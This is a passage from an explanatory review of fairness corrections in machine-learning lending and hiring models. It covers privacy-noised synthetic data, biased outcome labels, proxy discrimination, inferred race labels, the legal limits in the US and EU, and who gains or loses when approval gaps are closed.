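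A hospital or bank that can't share its records may release artificial ones instead. It can protect the people in the original data by generating the artificial records under differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the result. Changing one record can multiply the probability of any output by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon=0.05$ that factor is about 1.05, so the protection is strong, but the generator has to add a lot of noise.

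*Where to Intervene?* tests how well fairness corrections work under this noise. The benchmark used Adult, COMPAS, census income data from Utah and an artificial dataset with built-in bias. It covered twelve privacy levels, three kinds of model and eight fairness methods, and repeated each experiment 20 times. The models learned from privately generated records but were tested on held-out records from the original datasets.

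To compare methods that left different gaps, the benchmark measured each model's distance from perfect prediction with no disparity:

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12(1-U)^2+\tfrac12 m^2},$$

where $U$ is accuracy or a similar measure and $m$ is the gap in approval rates or true positive rates. In each comparison, the best post-processing result faced the best result from another stage.

| Post-processing against | Share of comparisons it won | Average advantage in distance |
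|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | 72.8% | 0.020 |
| In-processing | 79.2% | 0.029 |

For a model with 80% accuracy, an advantage of 0.029 is worth about as much as removing a 14-point gap without losing any accuracy. Weighting accuracy and disparity equally is a choice, and it matters because the in-processing methods kept accuracy close to that of an uncorrected model trained on synthetic data but removed less of the disparity. Exponentiated gradient made moderate improvements, while grid search made almost none.

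The two successful post-processing methods were the equalised-odds correction and reject option classification, which reverses decisions near the cut-off, much as the lender did in the running example. Both act on finished predictions, so they can use whatever signal remains despite the noise, whereas a training-time method has to learn both the prediction and the fairness correction from distorted records. A third post-processing method, which also tries to preserve calibration, was much less consistent.

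Post-processing might have had an unfair advantage because it fit its correction on a separate sample of original records. That sample also falls outside the privacy guarantee. The benchmark test was therefore repeated with privately generated records instead, and the two methods still offered the best trade-offs.

How well fairness corrections work depends on the type of disparity and the quality of the synthetic data. Across all stages, corrections reduced gaps in true positive rates and approval rates in nearly three-quarters of comparisons, but reduced gaps in accuracy between groups in only 40%. With a second data generator, the models stayed well below the performance they could reach on the original data, even when privacy protection was weak, and no correction at any stage made up for that loss.

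### Predicting the wrong outcome

Predicting a faulty outcome can lead to the wrong decisions even when the predictions are accurate. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial tool that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. It predicted future healthcare spending as a stand-in for illness. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Removing that disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

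*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) notes that the tool predicted costs equally well for both groups. A fairness correction that compared predictions with actual costs could therefore have had little to fix.

A hypothetical programme has 1,000 patients in each of two groups, A and B, and 400 in each group need extra care. In A, all 400 have high costs. In B, only 200 do, because the other 200 can't get treatment. Nobody else has high costs, and the model predicts high costs perfectly.

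| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients selected | 400 | 200 |
| True positive rate, measured against cost | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate, measured against cost | 0% | 0% |
| True positive rate, measured against need | 100% | 50% |

The model satisfies equalised odds exactly when its errors are measured against cost. A penalty for unequal error rates is therefore zero at any weight, and separate cut-offs have no gap to close. Both approaches leave half of B's sick patients without help, although the programme can report perfect accuracy and fairness as measured against cost.

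A demographic parity check would at least reveal a problem, because it doesn't use the recorded outcome. But the model can't distinguish B's 200 untreated patients from the 600 who don't need care. If the programme selects another 200 people from B to match A's rate, it will reach only about 50 of the untreated patients.

Better prediction doesn't help either. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) analyses a model that perfectly predicts a biased label. Suppose past assessors rated men $b$ points too high and women $b$ points too low. If an application suggests that its author is a man with probability $p$, the model's score includes an expected error of

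$$bp-b(1-p)=b(2p-1).$$

Changing only the details that reveal gender then moves the score by $2b$ times the change in $p$. The model has learned the assessors' bias as part of the outcome, even if it never receives gender as an input.

Narla cites a 2026 hiring study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampling the data to equalise base rates appeared to achieve parity on the usual measures. The researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they used data from audit studies, which compare the treatment of near-identical applicants.

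### Injecting the fault

With real data, researchers rarely know the correct outcomes, so they can't tell whether a correction moved decisions closer to them. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, avoided this problem by generating data from a known best rule. They corrupted only the training data, applied an equalised-odds correction and counted how often the result agreed with the best rule for new people. They used grid search for in-processing and Hardt and colleagues' group-specific cut-offs for post-processing.

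In one test, researchers randomly deleted people with good outcomes from the smaller group's records. Equalised odds can repair this fault if the groups' base rates are equal and the other conditions of an earlier theorem hold. Random deletion doesn't change the true positive rate, so equalising true positive rates still leads towards the right rule. If half of B's 400 repayers disappeared from the lender's records at random, a cut-off of 0.5 would still approve half of those who remained.

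The corrections needed a lot of data, even though the model had only seven parameters. In-processing agreed with the best rule for 83.7% of people with 300 training examples, 94.2% with 3,000 and 98.2% with 30,000. With 3,000 examples, the uncorrected model did better when 20% or less of the group's good outcomes were missing. Post-processing performed similarly, but with 300 examples and most of the good outcomes missing, it sometimes couldn't run because the base model gave everyone in a group the same prediction.

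Wrong labels were harder to correct. Akpinar and colleagues reversed 40% of the larger group's outcome labels and between 0% and 45% of the smaller group's. If half of each group truly had the good outcome and 10% of the smaller group's labels were reversed, the best rule would appear to have a true positive rate of 90% in the smaller group and 60% in the larger one. Equalised odds would count this 30-point difference as unfairness in the rule, although the reversed labels caused all of it. Enforcing equalised odds would therefore push the model away from correct decisions. Both approaches moved further from the best rule as the gap between the groups' label error rates grew.

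In-processing and post-processing performed about equally well on wrong labels when base rates were equal. When base rates differed by 20 points, in-processing stayed closer to the best rule. Akpinar and colleagues explain that their in-processing method could accept some disparity in return for accuracy, while their post-processing method enforced exact equality. Cruz and Hardt criticised this kind of unequal comparison, and relaxing the post-processing cut-offs might have removed the difference. In-processing did better here because it enforced a misleading constraint less strictly, so the result doesn't suggest that training can detect bad labels.

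The more direct remedy is to change the outcome the model predicts. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the maker of the health tool used data on more than 3.5 million patients to confirm the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of costs and active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. Choosing between possible outcomes may not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions using 1,024 patients, 3% of those available.

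An audit of error rates usually starts after an organisation has decided what to predict. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that auditors should ask who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and why the recorded outcome represents the real goal. In the hypothetical programme, asking those questions could reveal the 200 untreated patients. To find them among B's other patients, the programme would need a new score that predicts illness, because no cut-off on the cost score can separate them from people who are well.

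## What happens when group membership is unknown or may not be used?

Many organisations don't know an applicant's group when they make a decision, and others aren't allowed to use it. They can't set separate cut-offs for each group, so they may turn to a penalty in training. A model that doesn't take group membership as an input can narrow a gap between groups only through other information that differs between them, and this information is usually an imperfect guide to an applicant's group.

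### The price of blindness

Suppose the lender in the running example knows only each applicant's score. If it raises its single cut-off to approve only applicants who score 0.8, the approval gap narrows from 40 points to 30, and accuracy falls from 70% to 65%. Lowering the cut-off to approve everyone at 0.4 or above gives the same gap and accuracy. With a separate cut-off for each group, the lender could reach a 30-point gap at 69% accuracy, or close the gap completely at 66%.

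Moving a single cut-off changes decisions in both groups, so narrowing the gap takes more reversals. Refusing everyone who scores 0.6 reverses 500 approvals, 300 in A and 200 in B, and narrows the gap by only 10 points. A lender that knows the groups needs 100 reversals for the same result. Closing the gap completely would reduce the blind lender's accuracy to 50%, the same as approving everyone.

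Now suppose the lender also knows where people live. In this town 80% of A live in the north and 80% of B in the south. Within each group, northerners and southerners have the same scores and repay equally often, so neighbourhood adds nothing to the prediction. It still helps the lender close the gap:

| Change | Effect in A | Effect in B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse northerners who score 0.6 | 240 lose a loan | 40 lose a loan |
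| Approve southerners who score 0.4 | 40 gain a loan | 240 gain a loan |
| Approval rate afterwards | 50% | 50% |

The correction closes the gap, and accuracy is 64.4%, close to the 66% that a group-aware lender achieves. But 40 people in B lose loans, even though the correction was meant to help B. The lender now refuses a northerner from B with a score of 0.6 and approves a southerner from B with a score of 0.4, which could never happen with a separate cut-off for each group.

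How much blindness costs depends on how well the available information predicts the group. Here is the best accuracy the lender can reach with no approval gap:

| Applicants whose neighbourhood matches their group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 50.0% |
| 60% | 56.4% |
| 80% | 64.4% |
| 100% (same as knowing the group) | 66.0% |

Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, find the same dependence in general. For equal opportunity, they show that approving someone with features $x$ changes the gap in true positive rates in proportion to

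$$P(Y=1\mid x)\left[\frac{P(A\mid Y=1,x)}{P(A,Y=1)}-\frac{P(B\mid Y=1,x)}{P(B,Y=1)}\right].$$

If the features predict group membership poorly, the two fractions nearly cancel, and the lender has to reverse many decisions to close a small gap. Hou and Zhang warn that a blind rule may have no useful predictive power if the permitted gap is too small.

### How a penalty finds a proxy

A fairness penalty can make a model use neighbourhood even if the lender doesn't specify that it should. Suppose the lender trains a logistic regression on the original score and neighbourhood, with a penalty of λ times the squared gap in mean scores between groups A and B. Without the penalty, neighbourhood gets a weight of zero because it adds no information about repayment beyond the original score. Making the weight for northerners slightly negative barely changes the prediction loss, which is flat at its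 minimum, but it lowers more scores in A than in B and so immediately reduces the penalty. Any positive λ therefore gives neighbourhood some weight.

*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) demonstrates this with simulated hiring data for 2,000 people. Past employers had hired on experience alone. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, and women tended to have longer hair. The researchers trained a classifier under a published fairness constraint, giving it experience and hair length but not gender. The classifier selected men and women at nearly equal rates, but it rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because they had short hair, and it accepted some less experienced men with long hair.

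They found a milder version in real data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at almost the same rate, so the researchers added bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted gender only weakly (AUC 0.59). The constraint moved 43 students in the test data from admission to rejection. Five of them were women, all with features more typical of the male applicants.

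Separate cut-offs for men and women did better than the constraint on the same data. The uncorrected model admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate, and the constraint raised this to at most 77.6%. Separate cut-offs raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to almost 100% with a further accuracy loss of less than one percentage point. At matching accuracy, separate cut-offs reached approximate parity on four of five public datasets, and the constraint reached it on one.

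Lipton and colleagues also prove that, for any pair of approval rates, no blind rule is more accurate than group-specific cut-offs. The proof assumes the lender knows the true probabilities, and the experiments tested only one constraint, which relies on an approximation. A better training method might therefore narrow the difference in accuracy.

It wouldn't generally stop the reordering, though. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove that even the best possible blind score under demographic parity can reverse the order of two people in the same group. For two groups, this score depends on only two things about an applicant: the ordinary prediction, and a quantity proportional to

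$$\frac{P(A\mid x)}{P(A)}-\frac{P(B\mid x)}{P(B)}.$$

The second is an estimate of the applicant's group. A blind model that reaches parity as accurately as possible therefore estimates group membership, even if no one designed it to.

Quantile matching uses group membership to produce scores that work for every lender, whatever its cut-off. Without group membership, a single score may not work for all lenders, because the best rule for a strict lender may approve someone whom the best rule for a lenient lender refuses.

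### Looking inside the network

If models trained with a fairness penalty infer group membership, it should be recoverable from their internal layers. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, using neural networks trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They chose 72 pairs of a trait to predict and a protected trait, such as smiling and youth. For each pair, they trained networks with twelve different penalty weights, then measured how well a linear classifier could recover the protected trait from the network's last internal layer.

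Group membership tended to become easier to recover as the fairness penalty grew in 71 of the 72 pairs, and the relationship was statistically significant in 62. In one task, the network predicted whether people looked attractive, and the penalty targeted the gap between men and women. Recovery of gender rose by more than 8 points, to 98%.

A network could encode gender without using it, so Lohaus and colleagues built a comparison model that uses it openly. One output, $f(x)$, predicts the trait, and another, $g(x)$, predicts the protected characteristic. The decision depends on

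$$F(x)=f(x)+a_1\,g(x)+a_2,$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are constants chosen to bring the approval gap down. On the attractiveness task, this model could reproduce a penalised network's decisions about as well as a second penalised network trained from a different random start.

They then made each person appear to belong to the other group by replacing $g(x)$ with that group's median value and leaving everything else unchanged. In the imitations of the fairest networks, about 30% of decisions changed, compared with roughly 7% when they just retrained a network. On a smile-detection task, where the penalty had only narrowed the gap from 15 points to 10, few decisions changed and the test was inconclusive.

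The open version was also easier to control. When Lohaus and colleagues required an 80% cut in the approval gap, the open version achieved it on all eight tasks they report, and the penalty on one. The open version's accuracy was within a point of that of cut-offs that used the true label. Photographs reveal gender almost perfectly, so this case is close to the bottom row of the neighbourhood table. Loan applications usually reveal less. Lohaus and colleagues claim only that some fairness methods behave this way on some datasets.

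### Is using a proxy the same as using the group?

If the features determine the group exactly, so that $\text{group}=h(x)$ for some function $h$, then a model that isn't given the group can still copy any group-aware rule by calculating $h(x)$ first. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a model deserves as much legal suspicion as the rule it copies.

Outside that case, much depends on why a feature differs between groups. A penalty on the simulated hiring data could lower the weight on experience for everyone. Because men have more experience, this would narrow the gap without guessing anybody's gender, whereas rewarding long hair does involve such a guess. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) points out that people who condemn proxy discrimination disagree about whether it consists of a statistical association, a causal effect or an intention. Association alone wouldn't distinguish experience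 from hair length. A more useful test here is whether the feature would have had any weight without the penalty, which is true of experience but not of hair length.

Reordering people within a group is sometimes justified. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking individuals*, give an example in which women earn 10% less than men at every level of education. The records then understate women's prospects but still rank women correctly against each other, so separate cut-offs are enough. But if past managers had marked down only mothers, the recorded order among women would be wrong, and a good correction would have to change it. Goethals and colleagues prove that reordering makes sense only when bias distorts the order within the group.

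They also measured how much different methods reorder people, using neural networks on five datasets. Adversarial training reversed the order of roughly 3% to 16% of the pairs of people within each group. Another in-processing method almost completely reversed the rankings on bar-exam data.

Some of this reordering was an improvement. On Adult, adversarial training raised the AUC from 0.811 to 0.834 among women and from 0.826 to 0.843 among men, so it ranked people better within both groups. The researchers used default settings and didn't tune the networks, so ordinary variation between training runs may account for some of the changes. Their results show that in-processing reorders people, but counting reversed pairs doesn't reveal whether it treats them worse.

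A lender might try to avoid the whole problem by removing group information from the features before training. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) rules out the strongest version of this. Suppose a feature is equally common in both groups, and also equally common in both groups among repayers and among defaulters. If it occurs in a share $a$ of repayers and a share $b$ of defaulters, the running example's base rates give

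$$0.6a+0.4b=0.4a+0.6b,\quad\text{so}\quad a=b.$$

The feature is then just as common among people who repay as among people who default, so it can't help predict who will default. The same argument works whenever base rates differ. A lender can keep any predictive power only by accepting features that still carry some information about the group.

### Guessing the group to set the cut-offs

A lender that wants separate cut-offs but has no labels can infer them. The usual method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname with the racial make-up of the area where they live:

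$$P(r\mid \text{surname},\text{area})=\frac{P(r\mid \text{surname})\,P(\text{area}\mid r)}{\sum_{r'}P(r'\mid \text{surname})\,P(\text{area}\mid r')},$$

where $r$ is a racial or ethnic group. A later version adds first names. Both assume that, among people of the same race, names have nothing to do with where they live. Relatives who share a surname often live near each other, so this isn't quite true.

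Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested the version that uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. Of the people it labelled Black, 74% were Black and 22% were white. Of the Black voters, it labelled only 65% as Black and 32% as white. If a lender used these labels to apply a lower cut-off to Black applicants, about a third of those applicants would not get it.

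Wrong labels can also hide the disparity that remains after a correction. Suppose the lender in the running example treats northerners as A and southerners as B, which is right 80% of the time. It measures approval rates of 62% and 38%, a gap of 24 points, when the real gap is 40. It then closes the measured gap by refusing 120 northerners who score 0.6 and approving 120 southerners who score 0.4. Its audit now shows 50% approval for both northerners and southerners, but the real approval rates are still 61% in A and 39% in B.

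If the lender knows that its labels are right 80% of the time, it can recover the original gap by dividing the measured gap of 24 by 0.6. This stops working after the correction, because the decisions then also depend on neighbourhood, and dividing a measured gap of zero still gives zero. The lender needs at least a sample of people whose real group it knows.

In practice, errors in inferred group membership can make the measured gap larger or smaller. Xin and colleagues compared car-insurance prices for a standard driver across 100 North Carolina ZIP codes. With self-reported race, average premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters. Mislabeling people at random would have shrunk the measured difference to about $1.71, but using inferred race raised it to $3.42. The inference and the insurance prices both depend on location, so the people mislabeled aren't a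 random selection. Controlling for age, gender and local economic conditions reduced the difference to $1.74 with self-reported race and $2.27 with inferred race.

These results concern audits, but an organisation fitting cut-offs or a training penalty to inferred group labels would be trying to reduce the same distorted gap. Xin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that proxies alone can generally establish only a range that contains the true disparity.

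### Corrections that need no label at decision time

Some post-processing methods avoid asking for each applicant's group. FRAPPÉ does so by using the applicant's features, and FairScoreTransformer can do so by estimating the group. With two equally large groups and a target of equal mean scores, the formulas of Wei and colleagues reduce the price it puts on an applicant's score to

$$\mu(x)=c\,\big(2P(A\mid x)-1\big),$$

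where $c$ is the price for a known member of A. Someone with an 80% chance of belonging to A faces 60% of that price, whichever group they really belong to. For a northerner in B, the estimate points the wrong way.

Franks and Miroshnikov (2025), in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*, developed another version at the American lender Discover. They subtract a weighted sum of chosen functions from the finished score:

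$$f_\theta(x)=f_*(x)-\theta\cdot w(x).$$

Here $f_*$ is the base model, $w(x)$ holds the functions, and $\theta$ holds their weights. The functions may be features or parts of the original model. Gradient descent fits the weights to balance prediction error against disparity. As with FRAPPÉ, the lender needs group labels only to fit the correction and can try many penalty strengths without retraining the base model, which may be made of boosted trees.

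This correction still works through features that differ between groups, so it doesn't remove the proxy, but it does make the proxy easier to find. If the fitted weights subtract points for living in the north, the lender can see that and ask whether the model should use that feature. In a neural network trained with a penalty, the same adjustment would be hard to find among thousands of other weights.

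Another approach is to average over the possible groups. Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, take a model that uses group membership as an input, score each applicant once as a member of A and once as a member of B, and use the mean:

$$\hat f(x)=\tfrac12\big(f(x,A)+f(x,B)\big).$$

If the model scores an applicant 0.7 as a member of group A and 0.5 as a member of group B, the applicant gets 0.6 whichever group they belong to. This removes the model's direct use of the label but, as Arévalo and Oliva acknowledge, leaves neighbourhood, income and every other feature correlated with group unchanged. Their proof of demographic parity assumes that the features are unrelated to the group. In tests on Adult, COMPAS and German credit, the method cut the gap in approval rates by at most 38%, and accuracy stayed within half a point of the original.

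Averaging changes nothing for a model that never used the group label. Arévalo and Oliva also state that the remaining equalised-odds gap is at most half the average difference between the two scores. That can't be right in general, because if the running example's scores come from a model without group membership as an input, the two scores are always identical and the limit is zero, yet repayers have a mean score of 0.67 in A and 0.50 in B. An organisation that relied on this limit could certify a model with a large disparity.

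### What the law restricts

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more without adequate justification. Separate cut-offs for each group reduce unequal impact by treating groups differently, so the rules against the two kinds of discrimination can conflict.

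The conflict is sharpest in hiring. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as amended in 1991, forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lohaus and colleagues note that the ban applies even when the employer's purpose is affirmative action. It therefore applies directly to standard post-processing, including quantile matching within each group. It is arguable whether a model that ranks CVs counts as an employment test, but an employer that set a separate cut-off for women would take a serious legal risk.

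It is less clear whether Title VII also covers a penalised model that never receives the label. Lohaus and colleagues argue that it often does, because inferred race or sex can support a claim of disparate treatment. They add that their two-output model plainly treats groups differently, and that penalised networks that make the same decisions should be treated the same way in law. However, they found that retrained networks disagree about individuals, which makes it hard to show that a particular person lost out because of their sex.

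However, Lipton and colleagues observe that training with group labels but deciding without them resembles designing a fair test in advance, which they consider well aligned with the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. An employer can choose what a test measures before anyone takes it, even though it can't rescore the results by race. It is unclear how far that reasoning protects a fairness penalty that leads a model to reward long hair.

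Credit law constrains both approaches. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders can't use characteristics such as race or sex in lending decisions, and Franks and Miroshnikov read the Act as also forbidding their direct use as inputs when training a model. These limits rule out separate cut-offs for the lender in the running example and are a problem for counterfactual averaging, which needs a base model with the group as an input. Xin and colleagues add that lenders generally can't collect applicants' race or ethnicity except for mortgages, where federal law requires it. Many lenders would therefore have to infer group labels for a training penalty too.

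Regulators have themselves used inferred race to detect discrimination, most prominently in car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013. That doesn't necessarily mean a lender may use the same guesses to change its model, even if it discards them before making decisions. Lenders must also tell rejected applicants which factors counted against them. A lender that used neighbourhood to narrow a racial gap might have to give neighbourhood as a reason for rejecting a northerner from the group it wanted to help.

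Federal pressure to reduce disparate impact has weakened. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and that November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove disparate impact from its credit rules. Workers can still sue under Title VII's disparate-impact provision, which an executive order can't repeal. Organisations now have less reason to fear a federal case over an uncorrected model. But neither the order nor the bureau's move relaxed the limits on treating groups differently, so an openly group-aware correction still carries legal risk.

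Lohaus and colleagues note that European law leaves more room to correct indirect discrimination, its counterpart to disparate impact. The EU's AI Act also addresses the missing labels. Article 10 of the version adopted in 2024 lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers may do this only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends.

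These conditions suit a training penalty or a feature-based correction better than separate cut-offs. A provider could use ethnicity data to fit the model and then delete the data, whereas separate cut-offs would require the ethnicity of every new applicant. The 2024 wording covers companies that provide systems, so it is unclear whether it covers a bank that buys a model and sets its own cut-offs. The European Commission later proposed extending the permission to other systems and to the organisations that use them, and the EU amended the Act in 2026, so an organisation can't rely on the 2024 wording alone. Sex and age fall outside the EU's special categories of data, so this permission matters mainly for characteristics such as ethnicity, religion and health.

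A legal right to process data about group membership does not by itself make it lawful to treat people differently. An EU lender with lawful access to ethnicity data, for example, would still have to justify separate cut-offs for each ethnic group under equality law. A model trained with a fairness penalty could be challenged on the same grounds if it reconstructs ethnicity from other features.

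## Whose decisions change under each approach?

An approval gap of zero doesn't reveal who gained or lost a loan to produce it. The lender in the running example starts with approval rates of 70% in A and 30% in B. It could close the gap in any of these ways, and each reverses 400 decisions:

| Correction | Approval rate in both groups | Accuracy | Effect in A | Effect in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
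| Change both groups | 50% | 66% | 200 lose a loan, of whom 120 would repay | 200 gain a loan, of whom 80 repay |
| Approve more of B | 70% | 64% | None | 400 gain a loan, of whom 140 repay |
| Refuse more of A | 30% | 64% | 400 lose a loan, of whom 260 would repay | None |

Approving more applicants from group B and refusing more from group A give the same accuracy and the same gap, so they are the same point on a chart of accuracy against disparity. But they affect entirely different people, and the lender makes 1,400 loans under the first approach and 600 under the second.

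Any common approval rate from 40% to 60% gives the best achievable accuracy, so the number of loans can vary within that range. At 40%, 300 people in A lose a loan and 100 in B gain one, while at 60%, 100 in A lose one and 300 in B gain one. A lender that wants to take away as few loans as possible can therefore choose 60% without losing any more accuracy.

### Levelling down

Refusing 400 people in A without helping anyone in B is levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes the standard objection, which goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, that less inequality is not desirable if the only way to get it is to lower one group to the other's level. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell applied this criticism to fairness corrections in 2023 and, as Goethals and colleagues recount, warned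 that many of the methods in use can make every group worse off. The fairness definitions allow this because they compare groups with each other and set no minimum for any group.

Fairness corrections can greatly change the share of people who receive the favourable prediction. On the Adult dataset, where that prediction is a high income, the uncorrected network that Goethals and colleagues trained gave it to 24.7% of people. Separate cut-offs for each group lowered that share to 16.7%, and reject option classification raised it to 39.3%. A pre-processing method nearly eliminated the gap between groups by giving the favourable prediction to only 0.5% of people.

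In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) also applied reject option classification to Adult, but their version gave the favourable prediction to only about 9% of people. The same method can level down or up depending on its settings. Narla's Lending Club correction also came close to equality while treating most groups worse, flagging about 40% of borrowers in every income band.

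One reply is that hardly anyone cares only about equality. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, notes that most egalitarians also value the good being distributed, but argues that the objection still limits how much weight they can give to inequality, at least on one way of measuring it. To see how such a limit can arise, suppose the value of an outcome is the average approval rate minus $w$ times the approval gap. Refusing one more person in A lowers the average by 0.05 points and the gap by 0.1 points, so it counts as an improvement whenever $w$ is above 0.5, even though approvals also count towards the value.

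Deontic egalitarians object to inequality when it results from unjust treatment, so they needn't regard an equal outcome as better in itself. Their objection fits a lender whose gap comes from past discrimination better than one whose gap comes from differences in income, but neither lender can use it to choose which 400 decisions to change.

The practical way to prevent levelling down the better-off group is to require a minimum as well as equality. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* does this with a baseline for each group. If group A's baseline is its current approval rate of 70%, the lender can equalise the rates only by approving more applicants from group B. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose using minimum rates as the fairness constraint, to "level up" the group that is doing badly.

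Suppose the lender must approve at least 80% of the people who would repay in each group. Group A already meets this. Approving group B's 300 applicants at 0.4 raises B's true positive rate from 50% to exactly 80%. Accuracy is 67%, slightly higher than under exact equal opportunity, and nobody loses a loan.

Levelling up also has drawbacks. Of those 300 new borrowers, 180 default, so a lender that earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 3 on each default would lose 420 on them. Default also harms borrowers, so an approval isn't always a benefit. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi question the common view that group fairness criteria represent ideals of distributive justice. One reason to doubt that view is that the criteria measure decisions rather than their effects on people. A lender with money for only 1,000 loans can't level up, because every extra loan in B has to come from A. That is redistribution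 rather than levelling down, because someone gains.

### Similar group results, different people

Setting a separate cut-off for each group changes decisions for the applicants closest to the original cut-off, while retraining the model can change the score of anyone whose features are associated with a group, however far they are from the cut-off.

Researchers at Umeå University and the bank ING compared whose decisions change under each approach, in a project described on the European platform AI4Europe. They added bias to the German credit data by marking women as defaulters with a probability of 60%. They then corrected a logistic regression with adversarial debiasing and, separately, with reject option classification, which approved women and refused men in a band around the cut-off. The two corrected models had similar accuracy and fairness, but among the 300 test cases, reject option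 classification approved 53 women whom the adversarial model refused, and refused four women whom the adversarial model approved.

Those four women had features more typical of the women in the data, with an average of 3.81 on the researchers' index of typicality against 1.85 for the 53. Four people are far too few to establish a pattern, but it is plausible that an adversary does little for a woman who doesn't resemble most other women in the data, because it acts on signs of group membership in the features. This matches the hiring simulation by Lipton and colleagues, in which short-haired women lost out.

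Krco and colleagues made a broader comparison on five datasets. They tuned several methods to reach similar accuracy and disparity, then recorded whose decisions each method changed. Of the people whose decision was changed by at least one method, fewer than 9% had it changed by all of them. This is a demanding measure, because a single unusual method can bring the overlap close to zero. Some disagreement is also harmless, since the same rule can select different people with equal scores. If the lender twice draws 200 of A's 300 applicants at 0.6, about 267 people will be selected at least once, and only about 133 of them will be selected both times.

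They also ran each method ten times. For demographic parity, the table gives the average share of people whose decision changed, followed by the share whose decision changed in all ten runs:

| Method | Adult | COMPAS | Dutch census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs | 8.6%, 8.5% | 16.0%, 13.5% | 18.2%, 17.3% |
| Reject option classification | 11.2%, 11.2% | 13.6%, 13.6% | 47.7%, 47.7% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 11.6%, 4.2% | 16.5%, 1.5% | 20.7%, 13.0% |
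| Exponentiated gradient | 18.9%, 0.1% | 31.1%, 29.7% | 27.4%, under 0.1% |

Post-processing usually changed fewer decisions than in-processing and changed them for the same people each time, which makes sense because it starts from an existing model. However, reject option classification, a post-processing method, reversed almost half of the decisions in the Dutch data. Exponentiated gradient was unstable, probably partly because it chooses at random among classifiers to make its final decisions.

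Some changes also widened the gap between groups. On Adult, more than 37% of the changes under exponentiated gradient either gave a man the favourable prediction or took it from a woman. Krco and colleagues point out that these may be side effects of keeping the model accurate, but the method has to make further changes elsewhere to compensate for them.

A lender that wants a correction to change as little as possible would first have to decide how to measure change. The method in *Fairness-Aware Post-Processing in Supervised Classification* (Vancompernolle Vromman, Courtain and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose absolute changes in the scores, squared changes, or a mixture. Lowering one person's score by 0.4 and lowering four people's scores by 0.1 each are equal in absolute terms. In squared terms, the single large change counts four times as much (0.16 against 0.04), so the squared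 measure favours spreading the correction over many people.

They also propose a method that swaps decisions directly, and it had the best trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity across their five datasets. The lender can add a limit on total approvals, which would let it decide how far to level up or down before the method chooses individuals. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) argues for morally evaluating the algorithm that enforces a fairness metric as well as the metric itself. The seemingly technical choice between absolute and squared change illustrates why, because it determines who bears the correction.

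### Should the order within a group stay the same?

The main argument for monotone corrections is that nobody should lose to a member of the same group whom the model scored lower. An applicant from group A who scored 0.6 may accept losing to someone in A who scored 0.8, but refusing that applicant while approving someone in A who scored 0.4 is much harder to justify.

Cole and Williamson (2019), in *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness*, distinguish two complaints. Class resentment arises when a person would have done better as a member of another group with the same qualifications. Score resentment arises when a person does worse than someone with inferior qualifications, whichever group that person belongs to. By these definitions, separate cut-offs cause both. An applicant from group A who is refused with a score of 0.6 can point to approved applicants from group B with scores of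 0.6 and 0.4. Keeping the order within groups prevents only complaints about members of the same group.

Their own solution is a training method in which the model doesn't receive group membership and its score can never fall when a desirable input, such as a test result, rises. In a neural network, they enforce the second rule by keeping the relevant weights positive. They tried the method on simulated applicants whose chance of success rose with a single test result. An unconstrained model gave the majority 2.58 times the minority's odds of acceptance. Adding a fairness penalty cut the ratio to 1.13, but everyone with a result between 0.9 and 4.0 then had a lower chance of acceptance than someone with exactly 0.9. Their method reached 1.11 without that reversal, partly by making acceptance less certain for people with the highest results.

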